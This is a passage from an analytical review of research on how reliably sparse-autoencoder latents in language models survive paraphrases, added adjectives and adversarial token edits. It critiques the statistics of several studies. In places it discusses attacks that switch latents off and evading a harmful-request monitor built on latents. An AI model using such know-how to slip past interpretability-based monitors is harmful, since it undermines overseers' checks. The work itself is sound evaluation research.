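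1. They ran 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the language model and saved 15 short passages on which the latent was active. Each passage included the ten tokens before and after the one that activated the latent.
2. GPT-4.1-mini read the 15 passages, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten new ones. The prompt told it to keep whatever the passages had in common and to vary whatever varied among them.
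3. The sensitivity score is the share of new passages on which the latent was active.

For a latent that responds to watermelons, the real passages include one about the price of a Densuke watermelon, and the new ones include a list of sorbet ingredients. These two passages share only the property the latent is supposed to detect, so the sorbet passage is not a paraphrase of the other and would fail any meaning constraint.

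To check the new passages, annotators compared 102 passages with known activating examples, without being told where each passage came from. They called 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 genuine passages. They rated all 16 passages written for a different latent as weakly related or unrelated. At least one of the paper's three authors helped annotate, though the blinding limits the bias this could introduce. The small number of genuine passages is a bigger limitation, since their true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. A passage could also look right to the annotators but lack a detail that the latent responds to.

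Most of the latents that Tian and colleagues tested did well. In an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had labels that predicted their activity with a score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, 23 on no more than a fifth, and eight on none. For three of those eight, the reason may be that the new passages began with the words meant to activate the latent, with no context before them.

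These figures exclude many latents. Tian and colleagues dropped any latent with fewer than 15 examples, and any that was inactive on more than a tenth of its examples after they had cut those examples to short passages. The two rules removed 51% of the sampled latents in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in SAEs with a million. The second rule helps avoid mistaking missing context for low sensitivity, but it also removes latents that depend on longer stretches of text. Across 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before this filter and 0.98 after it, according to the paper's table.

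Among the latents that remained, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in the 65,000-latent SAEs to 0.85–0.87 in the million-latent ones. For a given dictionary size, SAEs with more active latents scored slightly higher. Both trends held when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents were active.

### Paraphrases and the size of the active set

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* tested paraphrases, mainly on TopK SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The "active budget" in its title is k, the number of latents the SAE keeps active, not a limit on changes to the text.

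GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the meaning and approximate length but use different words and sentence structure. The researchers then reviewed every pair by hand. The first collection began with two paraphrases of each of 150 texts, and they kept 295 of the 300 pairs. They don't report any ratings, a pass mark or the number of reviewers, and some of the paraphrases they kept are rather loose. For example, "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" becomes "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers".

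Tokens in a paraphrase rarely correspond exactly to tokens in the original. To make any two texts comparable, the researchers averaged the activations of all the tokens in each text (up to 64) and applied the SAE to the average. But the SAE had learned to reconstruct single-token activations, and it may work differently on an average of many tokens.

They grouped the latents by how often each was active in a separate sample of a million token activations. The table compares an SAE with 3,072 latents and k = 32 to one with 12,288 latents and k = 128.

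| Group | Active on | Number in the larger SAE | Sensitivity, smaller SAE | Sensitivity, larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.5–5% of activations | 2,599 | 0.650 | 0.585 |
| Medium | 5–50% | 511 | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Common | At least 50% | 24 | 0.998 | 0.956 |

Medium latents lost as much as rare ones, although the paper describes the loss as selective, falling on rare latents while common ones stay stable. The common group is also a weak comparison, because it has only 24 members and a latent that is active half the time will stay active through many paraphrases by chance. The researchers excluded the rarest latents from the "rare" group because they had too few cases to measure. These were active on less than 0.5% of the sample and made up about 8,800 of the larger SAE's 11,900 working latents.

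Longer training also reduced sensitivity. Rare latents in the larger SAE scored 0.793 after training on 200,000 token activations, 0.748 after a million and 0.585 after ten million. Over the same range, the SAE's reconstruction error fell by about 40%, so the most accurate SAE had the least stable latents.

Dictionary size and k both increased in the first comparison. To separate their effects, the researchers trained three SAEs at each combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents at each combination.

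| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while dictionary size made almost no difference. The direction of the effect is clear, but its exact size is less certain because the paper reports two sensitivities for what appears to be the same SAE design with the same amount of training, 0.585 in the main results and 0.454 in an appendix table. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

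This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose with the number of active latents, in TopK SAEs as well as other designs. Both results could be right, because the tests differ. Tian and colleagues' score measures whether a latent responds anywhere in a new passage. The passage may contain twenty or so tokens, and having more latents active at once makes the latent more likely to respond to each one. With an averaged activation, a latent has only one chance to respond. The studies also differ in how rare their latents were. Tian and colleagues accepted latents with as few as 15 examples in 2 million tokens, whereas even the least active "rare" latent in the GPT-2 study would be active about 10,000 times in that much text.

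### How a latent falls below the cutoff

How easily a rival can push a latent out of the top k depends on how far the latent's score is above the cutoff. Suppose that k is 4 and that five latents have these scores on a text and its paraphrase:

| Latent | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| B | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| D | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| E | 1.28 | 1.33 |

On the paraphrase, E's score passes D's, so E replaces D among the active latents. C's score falls thirty times as far as D's, but C stays active because it started well above the cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* defines the active margin as the distance from an active latent's score to the highest score that TopK rejected. On the original text, that score is E's, and the margin is 0.02 for D and 1.22 for C.

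The example also shows why a larger k might make the choice of latents less stable. If k were 2, the cutoff would fall between B and C, where the gap is 1.7, and a small shift could not reorder them. Scores tend to be closer together lower in the ranking, so a larger k usually means a smaller gap at the cutoff. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the gap between the last score kept and the first one rejected was below 0.01 for 10% of texts at k = 32, 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128.

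A latent can also become inactive while it is still in the top k, because these SAEs set negative scores to zero after the selection.

The researchers sorted the latents selected on the original texts into eight equal groups by active margin. On the paraphrases, 94.1% of the latents in the group nearest the cutoff were inactive, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it.

The figure for the nearest group probably overstates the loss. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs, so they seem to include every latent that TopK selected. Some of those latents must have had negative scores and so were never active. The paper notes this problem in its review of individual examples but doesn't say whether it affects the table.

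When a latent that dropped out was compared with one that stayed, the one that dropped out had the smaller margin 73% of the time at layer 8 and 75% to 85% of the time at six other layers. Guessing would give 50%. The drop rates in the eight groups would imply about 90% at layer 8, which is further evidence that those rates include cases of a different kind. The margin helps predict which latents a paraphrase will switch off, but less reliably than the fall from 94.1% to 0.6% suggests.

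A check on a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B avoids the counting problem because it covers only latents that were active on the original text. Paraphrasing switched off the latents nearest their thresholds 61.8% of the time and those farthest away 1.5% of the time, so instability near a cutoff is not limited to TopK SAEs. Across all 9,174 cases, paraphrasing switched off about 24% of the active latents. That is slightly less than the loss Li and colleagues measured after swapping in a single synonym, perhaps because they read the latents at one token, while this test averaged them over the whole text.

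### Training latents to survive a paraphrase

The researchers also tried to repair the instability by adding a penalty during training. For each latent active on the original text, the training procedure compares its score on the paraphrase, aᵢ(x′), with B(x′), a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff there. The penalty is proportional to

max(0, 0.01 − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

The penalty is zero once the latent's score is at least 0.01 higher than the scores of its nearest competing latents. The table shows how sensitive rare latents are with and without the penalty.

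| Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 148 pairs used to choose the method | 0.585 | 0.707 |
| GPT-2 small, 1,712 pairs from other texts | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.647 | 0.639 |

On GPT-2, the penalty raised sensitivity by 12.3 points on the first collection and 8.8 on the second, and hardly affected reconstruction. The gain on Qwen was only about two standard errors, and the change on Gemma was within the variation between training runs. The paper suggests that the penalty helps most when many texts have a crowded cutoff, as in GPT-2 and Qwen. But three models are little evidence for this, and Qwen had both the highest share of texts with a crowded cutoff (74%) and by far the most stable latents. The crowding measure may also not be comparable across models, because their scores are on different scales.

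The two GPT-2 rows use the same trained SAEs. Without the penalty, those SAEs scored 0.585 on one collection of paraphrases and 0.467 on the other. That difference is larger than the amount by which the penalty changed the score on the second collection.

Training the SAE to widen the gap between the last latent kept and the first rejected did not help. The share of texts with a very small gap halved, from 54% to 27%, but reconstruction error quadrupled, about a quarter of the latents stopped working, and the sensitivity of rare latents fell to 0.428.

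It is also unclear how much of the successful repair depends on meaning. As a control, the researchers checked whether rare latents active on one text were also active on a paraphrase of a different text.

| Rare latents still active on | Without the penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the same text | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| A paraphrase of a different text | 45.2% | 50.7% |

The repair raised the first figure by 6.5 points and the second by 5.5, so most of the improvement seems to come from latents being active more often in general. Even without the repair, 45% is a high rate for latents that are active on at most 5% of single-token activations. Averaging over tokens may partly explain this, since a latent that responds to a common word could be active on the average of many texts. Whatever the reason, much of the 69% has little to do with the meaning of the particular text.

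*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) scores how well a paraphrase preserves meaning by whether the latents of an SAE on a separate model persist. If that SAE behaves like the ones above, some sound paraphrases will score too low, and unrelated text will score above zero.

### Adding an adjective

A paraphrase changes the wording throughout a text, which makes it hard to tell which change affected a latent. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) made much smaller changes. They started with sentences such as "This is a shovel." and added up to five compatible adjectives, one at a time. They did this for 200 nouns, using adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition, and always read the latents at the noun.

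They reasoned that a shovel does not become less of a shovel because it is yellow. If each latent stands for a separate concept, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The lost-latent rate measures how far an SAE departs from this:

lost-latent rate = (latents active on the plain noun but not on the longer phrase) / (latents active on the plain noun)

For example, if 80 latents are active on "shovel" and 52 of them are still active on "yellow shovel", 28 have turned off, so the rate is 28/80, or 35%. Latents that are active only on "yellow shovel" don't affect the rate.

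The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. With a single adjective, it was lowest in early layers and rose to around 50% in deep layers. Using five adjectives typically added about another 20 percentage points, but the first one usually had the largest effect. The pattern was broadly similar in models from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 27B and in several SAE designs.

Adding an adjective deliberately changes the meaning, unlike paraphrasing, so the original and edited sentences would fail a two-way entailment test. The edit is assumed only to preserve the original content. This is plausible for the noun's meaning, but latents may track other things. In "This is a shovel", the noun directly follows "a", and a latent for that pattern ought to switch off when "yellow" is inserted between them. The large effect of the first adjective would fit this explanation, although Bolik and colleagues suggest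 only that the model may treat a described noun differently from a bare one.

SAEs can keep and add latents in this way under the right conditions. Bolik and colleagues created artificial activations from known, nearly independent features, trained SAEs on them, and compared the latents for pairs of features with the latents for each feature alone. In their small-scale tests, the match usually scored between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is perfect. The artificial features combine by addition, but a real model may not combine "yellow" and "shovel" that way.

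### Where the lost latents went

A latent missing at one layer may have been active at an earlier one, so Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the model's earlier layers. In their main example, Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually at the noun. The share was lower for latents lost in early and late layers. This evidence is indirect because an SAE trained on one layer may be inaccurate on another, but some of the "shovel" information was probably present before it disappeared from the SAE's output.

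They also looked at the encoder's scores for these latents. A strongly negative score would suggest that the adjective had suppressed the latent, while a score near zero would suggest that the latent's signal had faded. On Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had scores near zero at the noun.

For JumpReLU SAEs like this one, however, "near zero" covers every score from minus the latent's threshold to plus the threshold. A latent that just missed its threshold counts the same as one with no signal, so the 80% doesn't show how many latents narrowly dropped out.

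Other models gave different results. In Mistral 7B, nearly all of these latents had negative scores, while in GPT-2 few fell into either category. Differences in SAE design may partly explain this. The SAEs for both models lack learned thresholds, so Bolik and colleagues counted scores between −0.1 and 0.1 as near zero. The GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, which keeps only the highest-scoring latents active, so a latent can fit neither category if it scores well above 0.1 but is inactive because others score higher.

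Bolik and colleagues point out that TopK SAEs can't pass the adjective test. If k is 32 and 32 latents are active on "shovel", every latent that "yellow" adds must replace one of them. Eight new latents would mean a lost-latent rate of at least 25%, even if the model represented the shovel exactly as before. But this can't be the main cause of the losses, because SAEs without a fixed limit on active latents lost a similar share of them.

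Bolik and colleagues examined two other explanations. One is feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific concept replaces a more general one. For example, a "yellow shovel" latent might replace a "shovel" latent. The Gemma SAEs use a training method designed to reduce absorption, but they showed the same pattern as the other SAEs. The other explanation is interference, in which adding new content disturbs latents whose directions overlap with it. Adding random mixtures of latent directions to the activations of Gemma models switched off comparable shares of latents in some early and middle layers. With real adjectives, however, losses grew with depth, so interference probably explains only part of the effect.

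Bolik and colleagues describe their results as a mismatch with human judgements of conceptual change, but they collected no ratings of the adjective phrases. Their human data come from a separate test, which used published ratings of how typical an item is of its category, such as a robin or a penguin among birds. Items rated as more typical did not consistently share more active latents with their category's name, and the correlations fluctuated around zero for most categories. The model's own activations matched the ratings little better, so the SAE may simply reflect a model that organises concepts differently from people.

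Removing a property can be as imprecise as adding one. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemini rewrote texts to remove the property that a chosen latent appeared to track. For a latent labelled as tracking introductory phrases, the rewrites reduced its activation by an average of 9% of the amount needed to switch it off, while the other active latents changed by 26%. For one labelled as tracking punctuation, the figures were 1% and 22%. The labels may be wrong, or the rewrites may have failed to remove the property. Failure is likely for punctuation, since ordinary prose can hardly avoid full stops.

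## When does a changed latent count as an error?

When a latent switches off after someone alters a text, it may be unreliable or it may be responding correctly. Whether the change counts as an error depends on what was supposed to stay the same, which could be the meaning of the whole text, the language model's internal state, or whether the latent's label applies to the text. Often all three change together or none does, but a latent can also change when only one of them has.

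### Three standards of sameness

Under the meaning standard, a change in a latent is an error if the altered text means the same as the original. Most paraphrase tests use this standard. Under the state standard, a change is an error if the model's activation h stays the same, since an SAE is supposed to describe the model. Under the label standard, a change is an error if the latent's label fitted the original text and still fits the altered one.

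If "the same state" means exactly the same h, no changed latent can count as an error under the state standard, because the encoder computes the latents from h alone. "The same state" therefore has to mean that h has changed very little. The table uses this looser sense for three cases in which a latent switches off.

| What happens | Meaning of the text | Model's state | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
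| "Colgate to cut workforce" becomes "Colgate to expand workforce", and the latent "company news" switches off | Changed | Nearly the same | Still true |
| An engineer compresses the model, and "company news" switches off on the unaltered headline | Same | Changed | Still true |
| "Color" becomes "colour", and the latent "American spelling" switches off | Same | Nearly the same | Now false |

The first loss would not count as an error under the meaning standard, even though the new headline is still company news and the label would mislead anyone who relied on it. The change in the spelling latent counts as an error under both the meaning standard and the state standard, even though the latent behaved exactly as its label describes.

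The compression case resembles an experiment in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), which studies quantization, a way to shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely. The SAE stayed fixed and only the model's weights changed, but the latents changed too. A lost "company news" latent is an error for someone who wants to know what the text is about, but its absence may be accurate for someone who wants to know what the compressed model represents.

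A small movement of h can switch a latent off only if the latent's score is close to its threshold. The encoder's score for a latent is w · h plus an offset, where w is that latent's row of weights, so the score can change by at most the length of w times the distance that h moves. Suppose w has length 1 and a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 4. A movement of 0.05 may be enough to switch the latent off if its score is 4.02, but h has to move by at least 5 if its score is 9. A latent that switches off from far above its threshold is therefore evidence that the model's state changed.

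### What a linear probe can show

Li and colleagues relied on the state standard when they argued that their attacks left the model largely undisturbed. They cited linear probes, which could almost always still detect each text's topic, sentiment or harmfulness.

A JumpReLU latent, like a linear probe, compares a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h with a threshold, and either one can change without the other. Suppose that h has only two entries, 3 and 4, and that the probe uses only the first while the latent uses only the second, with a threshold of 2. An attack changes h to 3 and 0.5. The latent correctly switches off, even though the probe's reading is unchanged, because h has moved by 3.5, which is 70% of its original length.

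In Gemma 2 9B, h has 3,584 entries. A probe's output depends on only one direction in that space, so h can move in the other 3,583 without affecting it. Even along that one direction, a yes-or-no probe gives the same answer when the value falls from far above its cutoff to just above it. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the rest of the activation was unchanged, and most latents get their scores from the rest.

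Two other measurements would be more informative. The experimenter could report how far h moved, compared with how far it moves after a good synonym and after a change of subject, and could train a probe for the property named in the latent's label. If the probe still detected company news after the latent had switched off, the activation would probably still contain the information and the encoder would have missed it, perhaps because of the interference that Bolik and colleagues tested. If the probe failed too, it would be more likely that the model's state had changed.

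### Latents that should switch off under a faithful paraphrase

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which depends on wording as well as meaning. A model therefore has to keep track of whether a passage is in the past tense, uses British spelling or sounds formal. If an SAE describes the model well, some of its latents will track these properties, and a faithful paraphrase should switch some of them off. "In 1969 astronauts land on the Moon" reports the same event as "In 1969 astronauts landed on the Moon", but a latent for past-tense verbs should be active only on the second. A latent for the word "commence" should switch off when a paraphrase replaces that word with "start".

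*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* describes sensitivity under paraphrase as "a reliability probe, not a semantic oracle", because some rare latents may encode details of wording or grammar that a paraphrase changes.

Nobody knows how many such latents there are, so they may be common enough to affect an average. Their share may also differ between the groups that researchers compare. In that study, for example, rare latents were less stable than common ones, which may mean that they are less reliable or that more of them stand for particular words.

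More careful paraphrasing would not solve the problem, because a latent can correctly change even when two inputs have exactly the same meaning. Chemists write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES, which allows several strings for one molecule. For example, "CCO" and "OCC" are both ethanol. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared an SAE's latents on rewritten strings using the Jaccard index, the number of latents active on both strings divided by the number active on either. The index was about 0.97 in the earliest layers but varied with depth, and the paper concludes that the latents track a fraction of the chemical concepts when the order changes. Some of the changes may be correct, since a latent for strings that begin with oxygen should be active on "OCC" but not on "CCO".

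### Checking whether the label is still true

The alternative is to judge each latent by its own label. The table shows what three latents should do on four altered versions of "Colgate to cut workforce".

| Altered headline | "Job losses" | "The word 'cut'" | "A company is named" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colgate to slash workforce | On | Off | On |
| Colgate to expand workforce | Off | Off | On |
| Colgate plans job cuts | On | Unclear | On |
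| Colgate mycelium cut workforce | Unclear | On | On |

Each edited headline has to be judged separately for each of the three latents. Replacing "cut" with "slash" preserves the headline's meaning, yet one latent should switch off. The nonsense headline fails any meaning constraint but is still a good test of two of the latents.

A test of this kind could run as follows.

1. Write down the label and where it applies, before looking at any altered text. Labels usually describe what a latent does at particular words, so a latent labelled from its activity at verbs needs to be read at the verb. Reading it at the end of an added prompt, as in the main attacks of Li and colleagues, tests something else.
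2. Choose texts for which the label is true and the latent is active, and alter them.
3. Have judges who cannot see the activations decide whether the label is true of each altered text. Set the unclear cases aside.
4. Calculate two error rates.

miss rate = (altered texts with a true label and the latent off) / (altered texts with a true label)

false-alarm rate = (altered texts with a false label and the latent on) / (altered texts with a false label)

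Suppose that the label still fits 150 of 200 altered texts, and that the latent is off on 30 of those 150 and on 40 of the other 50. The latent switched off on 35% of the texts, but 40 of those 70 changes were correct. The miss rate is 20% (30 of 150), and so is the false-alarm rate (10 of 50). The miss rate on unaltered texts is also needed for comparison, since a latent that misses 20% of ordinary cases was unreliable before the attack.

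The size of the edits can distort the comparison. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) examined SAEs on models of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. The latents seemed to respond specifically to the removal of the alpha rhythm, a regular brain oscillation. Much of this specificity disappeared when the control edit distorted the recording equally. The paper leaves open whether matching edit sizes matters as much for text. Experimenters could still pair every edit that makes a label false with one of equal size that keeps it true. If a latent switched off equally often after both, it would be responding to something other than its label.

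### When the label is wrong

One objection to the label-level test is that the label may be faulty, like the overly broad "stop" label that Gao and colleagues recall. The test would record a miss on "please stop" even though the latent was consistent, so it measures the latent and its label together.

The distinction between a wrong label and an unstable latent hardly matters to people who use the labels, because both are equally misleading, but it matters to whoever has to fix the problem. The natural way to tell them apart is to revise the label to account for the failures, then test it on new texts. If the revised label fits those too, the latent was sound. The texts must be new because any label can be made to fit past failures by adding exceptions. For example, "verbs such as 'hurled', unless 'Mesozoic' came earlier" would fit one of the attacks by Li and colleagues without explaining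 it.

A latent sometimes stays inactive where its label applies, for reasons that rewriting that one label can't neatly capture. Feature absorption can switch off a latent labelled "words that start with s" at the word "short" because a latent for "short" has taken its place. With TopK, a latent can also drop out only because others outrank it. One could argue that a TopK label means "present, and among the k strongest", in which case the latent's inactivity is not an error. Its score before the cutoff would show whether the evidence for its feature had weakened. Someone who sees only the active latents would still be misled about whether the feature is present.

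### Supposed reasoning latents

The most extensive test of this kind examined latents labelled "reasoning". Several research groups have looked for such latents by comparing activations on worked solutions with those on ordinary text. Worked solutions also contain many more words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that responds only to such words would pass the comparison. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) therefore set three requirements for a genuine reasoning latent. It must be active on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when a paraphrase keeps the logic.

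They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they took the 100 latents whose peak activation differed most between reasoning texts and general web text. They found the tokens that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text, either at the start, spread throughout, in place of random words, or with their usual context. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation. The table averages their counts over the 14 combinations for their three main models.

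| Effect of the inserted tokens | Average share of latents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues say that 45% to 90% of the latents activate after the insertion of a few tokens, which is too strong because the figure includes small effects. With a d of 0.2, the activations before and after insertion overlap by about 92% if both follow a bell curve. Ma and colleagues also classified each latent by the insertion method that affected it most, which favours larger effects. The 44% of latents with large effects is better evidence that inserting a few tokens can affect many latents.

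They then tried to refute the reasoning label for 248 latents that the insertions had barely affected. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, guessed what pattern each latent responded to and wrote two kinds of text. The first kind contained the pattern but no reasoning, and a text counted as a false positive if the latent reached at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning samples. The second kind paraphrased a reasoning text that had strongly activated the latent, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three false positives and three false negatives.

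None of the 248 latents was classed as a genuine reasoning latent, and 236 were classed with high confidence as responding to something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems, such as "We are given". These latents activated on other texts with those phrases but not on reasoning without them.

The score of zero out of 248 came from a search for counterexamples. Finding three failures of each kind after ten rounds doesn't show how often a latent fails on ordinary text, and a latent that was right 95% of the time might have been rejected. The thresholds also apply only to activation, so a text could qualify as a counterexample without anyone confirming that it contained no reasoning, or that the paraphrase had kept the logic. The same language model wrote the texts and interpreted the results. A useful control would be to test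 whether a latent that clearly deserves its label passes the procedure.

Under the state standard, a latent's activation on the inserted words may also be correct rather than an error. The phrase "let us consider" may lead a model to predict that reasoning will follow, and a latent that tracks this prediction should then activate.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such cues. In their simplified model, the activation for a reasoning text is the sum of a cue, which always points in the same direction, and a varied part spread evenly at random over many directions. The pressure for few active latents removes anything below a cutoff. Suppose the cue and the varied part both have size 1, the varied part covers 100 directions, and the cutoff is 0.3. The cue survives at 0.7. The varied part has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction, so most of it falls below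 the cutoff, and by their bound less than 0.3% of its squared size remains. They assume that reasoning has no steady direction of its own. If it had one, the SAE could keep it as easily as the cue.

The results are strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for these latents, but much weaker evidence against the latents themselves, since one that reliably detects "Let's break down" would still be usable under a narrower label. Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that some latents mix cues with reasoning, or that information about reasoning is spread over many latents.

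### Does an attack have to preserve meaning?

Security researchers have long disputed whether an attack must keep the text natural or its changes unnoticed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by the limits they face. Some might need undetectable changes. Others must only preserve the content, produce something that looks genuine, or deliver a particular message, and some face no limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no compelling example. A spammer writes the message from scratch and cares only that the advertisement arrives. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can visibly crop the picture because viewers don't mind. Subtlety can help an attacker avoid detection for longer, but it is rarely essential.

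In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make a similar case for text. They argue that most research mixes up several purposes of text attacks, including security, evaluation and explanation, and that security research should start from the goals of real attackers.

The opposing view also has good arguments. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, points out that altering a text must leave the correct output unchanged, since otherwise the model may be right to change its output. Dyrmishi and colleagues want human perceptibility to be a main criterion of success, which makes sense for any system where a person checks the text.

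Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the attack is clear. Li and colleagues attack latents because their labels may be unfaithful and because someone may deliberately evade a monitor built on the latents. For evasion, the altered request doesn't have to read naturally, but it must keep its harmful content, because a monitor would be right to let a harmless request through.

Someone testing whether a label is faithful has to hold the labelled content fixed instead. The rest of the sentence can change, even into nonsense, as long as the label is clearly still true. The "Office UITableView" headline is therefore a fair test of a latent for profits, but not of one for retail firms. Unnatural texts can prove that a latent sometimes fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails on texts that people actually write.

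Gilmer and colleagues also describe a use for small changes that is unrelated to stealth. If a change is small enough, the tester can reuse the original's correct answer without checking it again. In text, this works only for labels that the edit cannot affect. After "cut" becomes "expand", the headline still names a company, but the tester needs to recheck whether it reports job losses.

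## How does the choice of budget raise or lower apparent fragility?

Apparent fragility is how unstable latents look in a given test. It depends partly on the SAE and partly on which altered texts the test allows and how it picks among them. A looser budget is guaranteed to make latents look more fragile only if the test reports the worst case and its search is certain to find it.

### Does a looser budget always make latents look worse?

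Suppose that a strict test allows a set of altered texts S, and a looser test allows a larger set S′ that includes all of S. For any measure d of the change in the latents,

max of d over S ≤ max of d over S′

Every altered text allowed under a strict limit is also allowed under a looser one, so the worst case under the looser limit is at least as bad. A text that disrupts the latents within the strict limit therefore counts as a failure under every looser limit too. If no text within the looser limit changes the latents much, then no text within the strict limit does either. But only an exhaustive check or a proof can establish this stability, because a search can miss a text that disrupts the latents.

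A looser perturbation limit can make latents look more robust when the search is incomplete. Suppose an attacker may query the model 50 times. If the strict limit allows 50 texts, one of which succeeds, the attacker can try them all and find it. If the looser limit allows 10,000 texts, 20 of which succeed, 50 random tries would find a successful one only about 10% of the time.

Such reversals seem uncommon in attacks on classifiers. When Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time from their strict attack and kept the same search method, the success rate rose by at least half a percentage point in all 15 combinations of constraint and dataset.

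If a test reports an average, loosening the budget can raise or lower the result, even when the test covers every allowed text. Suppose five synonym substitutions each remove 30% of the active latents. If a looser rule also admits 15 punctuation changes that each remove 10%, the average loss falls from 30% to 15%, while the worst case stays at 30%. Feature sensitivity is an average over paraphrases, so a looser definition of "paraphrase" could move it either way.

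The inequality also requires one set to contain the other, which isn't true of the one-token attacks of Li and colleagues and the paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. A one-token budget excludes almost every full paraphrase, and a paraphrase can't turn "Office Depot" into "Office UITableView". We therefore can't tell from the two tests' limits alone which should disturb the latents more.

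### Correcting a success rate for invalid texts

If a test had no meaning constraint, the experimenter can correct its success rate afterwards, as with TextFooler above. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of texts and judges accept 20% of the successful altered texts as valid. The corrected success rate is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%.

This 18% is a lower bound on the share of texts for which a valid attack exists. For another 72% of texts, the search returned an altered version that judges rejected. A search confined to valid texts might have found a different version that worked. If s is the success rate, a the share of successes that judges accept, and v the share of texts with a valid attack, then

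s × a ≤ v ≤ s

The upper limit holds only if the original search was perfect, meaning that the 10% of texts on which it failed have no successful altered version, valid or not.

The true figure could be almost anywhere in this range. Suppose each vulnerable text has ten successful altered versions, and each version has an independent 20% chance of being valid. At least one of the ten would be valid 89% of the time, so a valid attack would exist for 80% of all texts. If each vulnerable text had only one successful version, the figure would be 18%. The correction gives the same result in both cases, but continuing the search after finding a successful but invalid version can tell them apart.

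*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark built from the outputs of attacks on classifiers, shows how much curation can lower apparent fragility. Curation removed 86% to 96% of the outputs on average, depending on the task. On QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it removed about 95% of the outputs and left an average attack success rate of 3.9%.

The acceptance share depends on the acceptance rule as well as on the texts. *Adversarial GLUE* kept a text only if at least four of five annotators chose its original label. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave altered texts the correct label 72% of the time. If five such people judged every text independently, with the same accuracy on each, at least four would be right for only 57% of texts. The four-vote rule would therefore give a corrected success rate about a fifth lower than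 a single judge would for the same texts. Both the rule and the 72% figure concern only the label, which is easier to preserve than the full meaning.

A test that measures overlap has no success rate to multiply, but a similar bound is possible. If judges accept an altered text, the change it caused is a lower bound on the worst valid change for that original. If they reject it, the average change from good synonyms can replace it, because an average is never larger than the maximum. For example, if an attack changes 75% of the top latents on each of ten headlines, judges accept two of the altered headlines, and synonyms change 30% on average, the bound is (2 × 75% + 8 × 30%) / 10, or 39%. Calculating this bound for the attacks of Li and colleagues requires human ratings of the altered texts.

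### Is it the choice of token or the search?

On the larger SAE for Gemma 2 9B, replacing one token with a synonym removed 31% of the overlap with the original, while the untargeted attacks of Li and colleagues removed roughly 70–80%. This gap combines the effects of allowing any token and of searching for the most damaging one. Separating these effects takes four experiments, one for each combination of token restriction and search, and Li and colleagues ran two of them.

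| | Average, no search | Search for the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms only | 31% of overlap lost | Not run |
| Any token | Not run | Roughly 70–80% lost |

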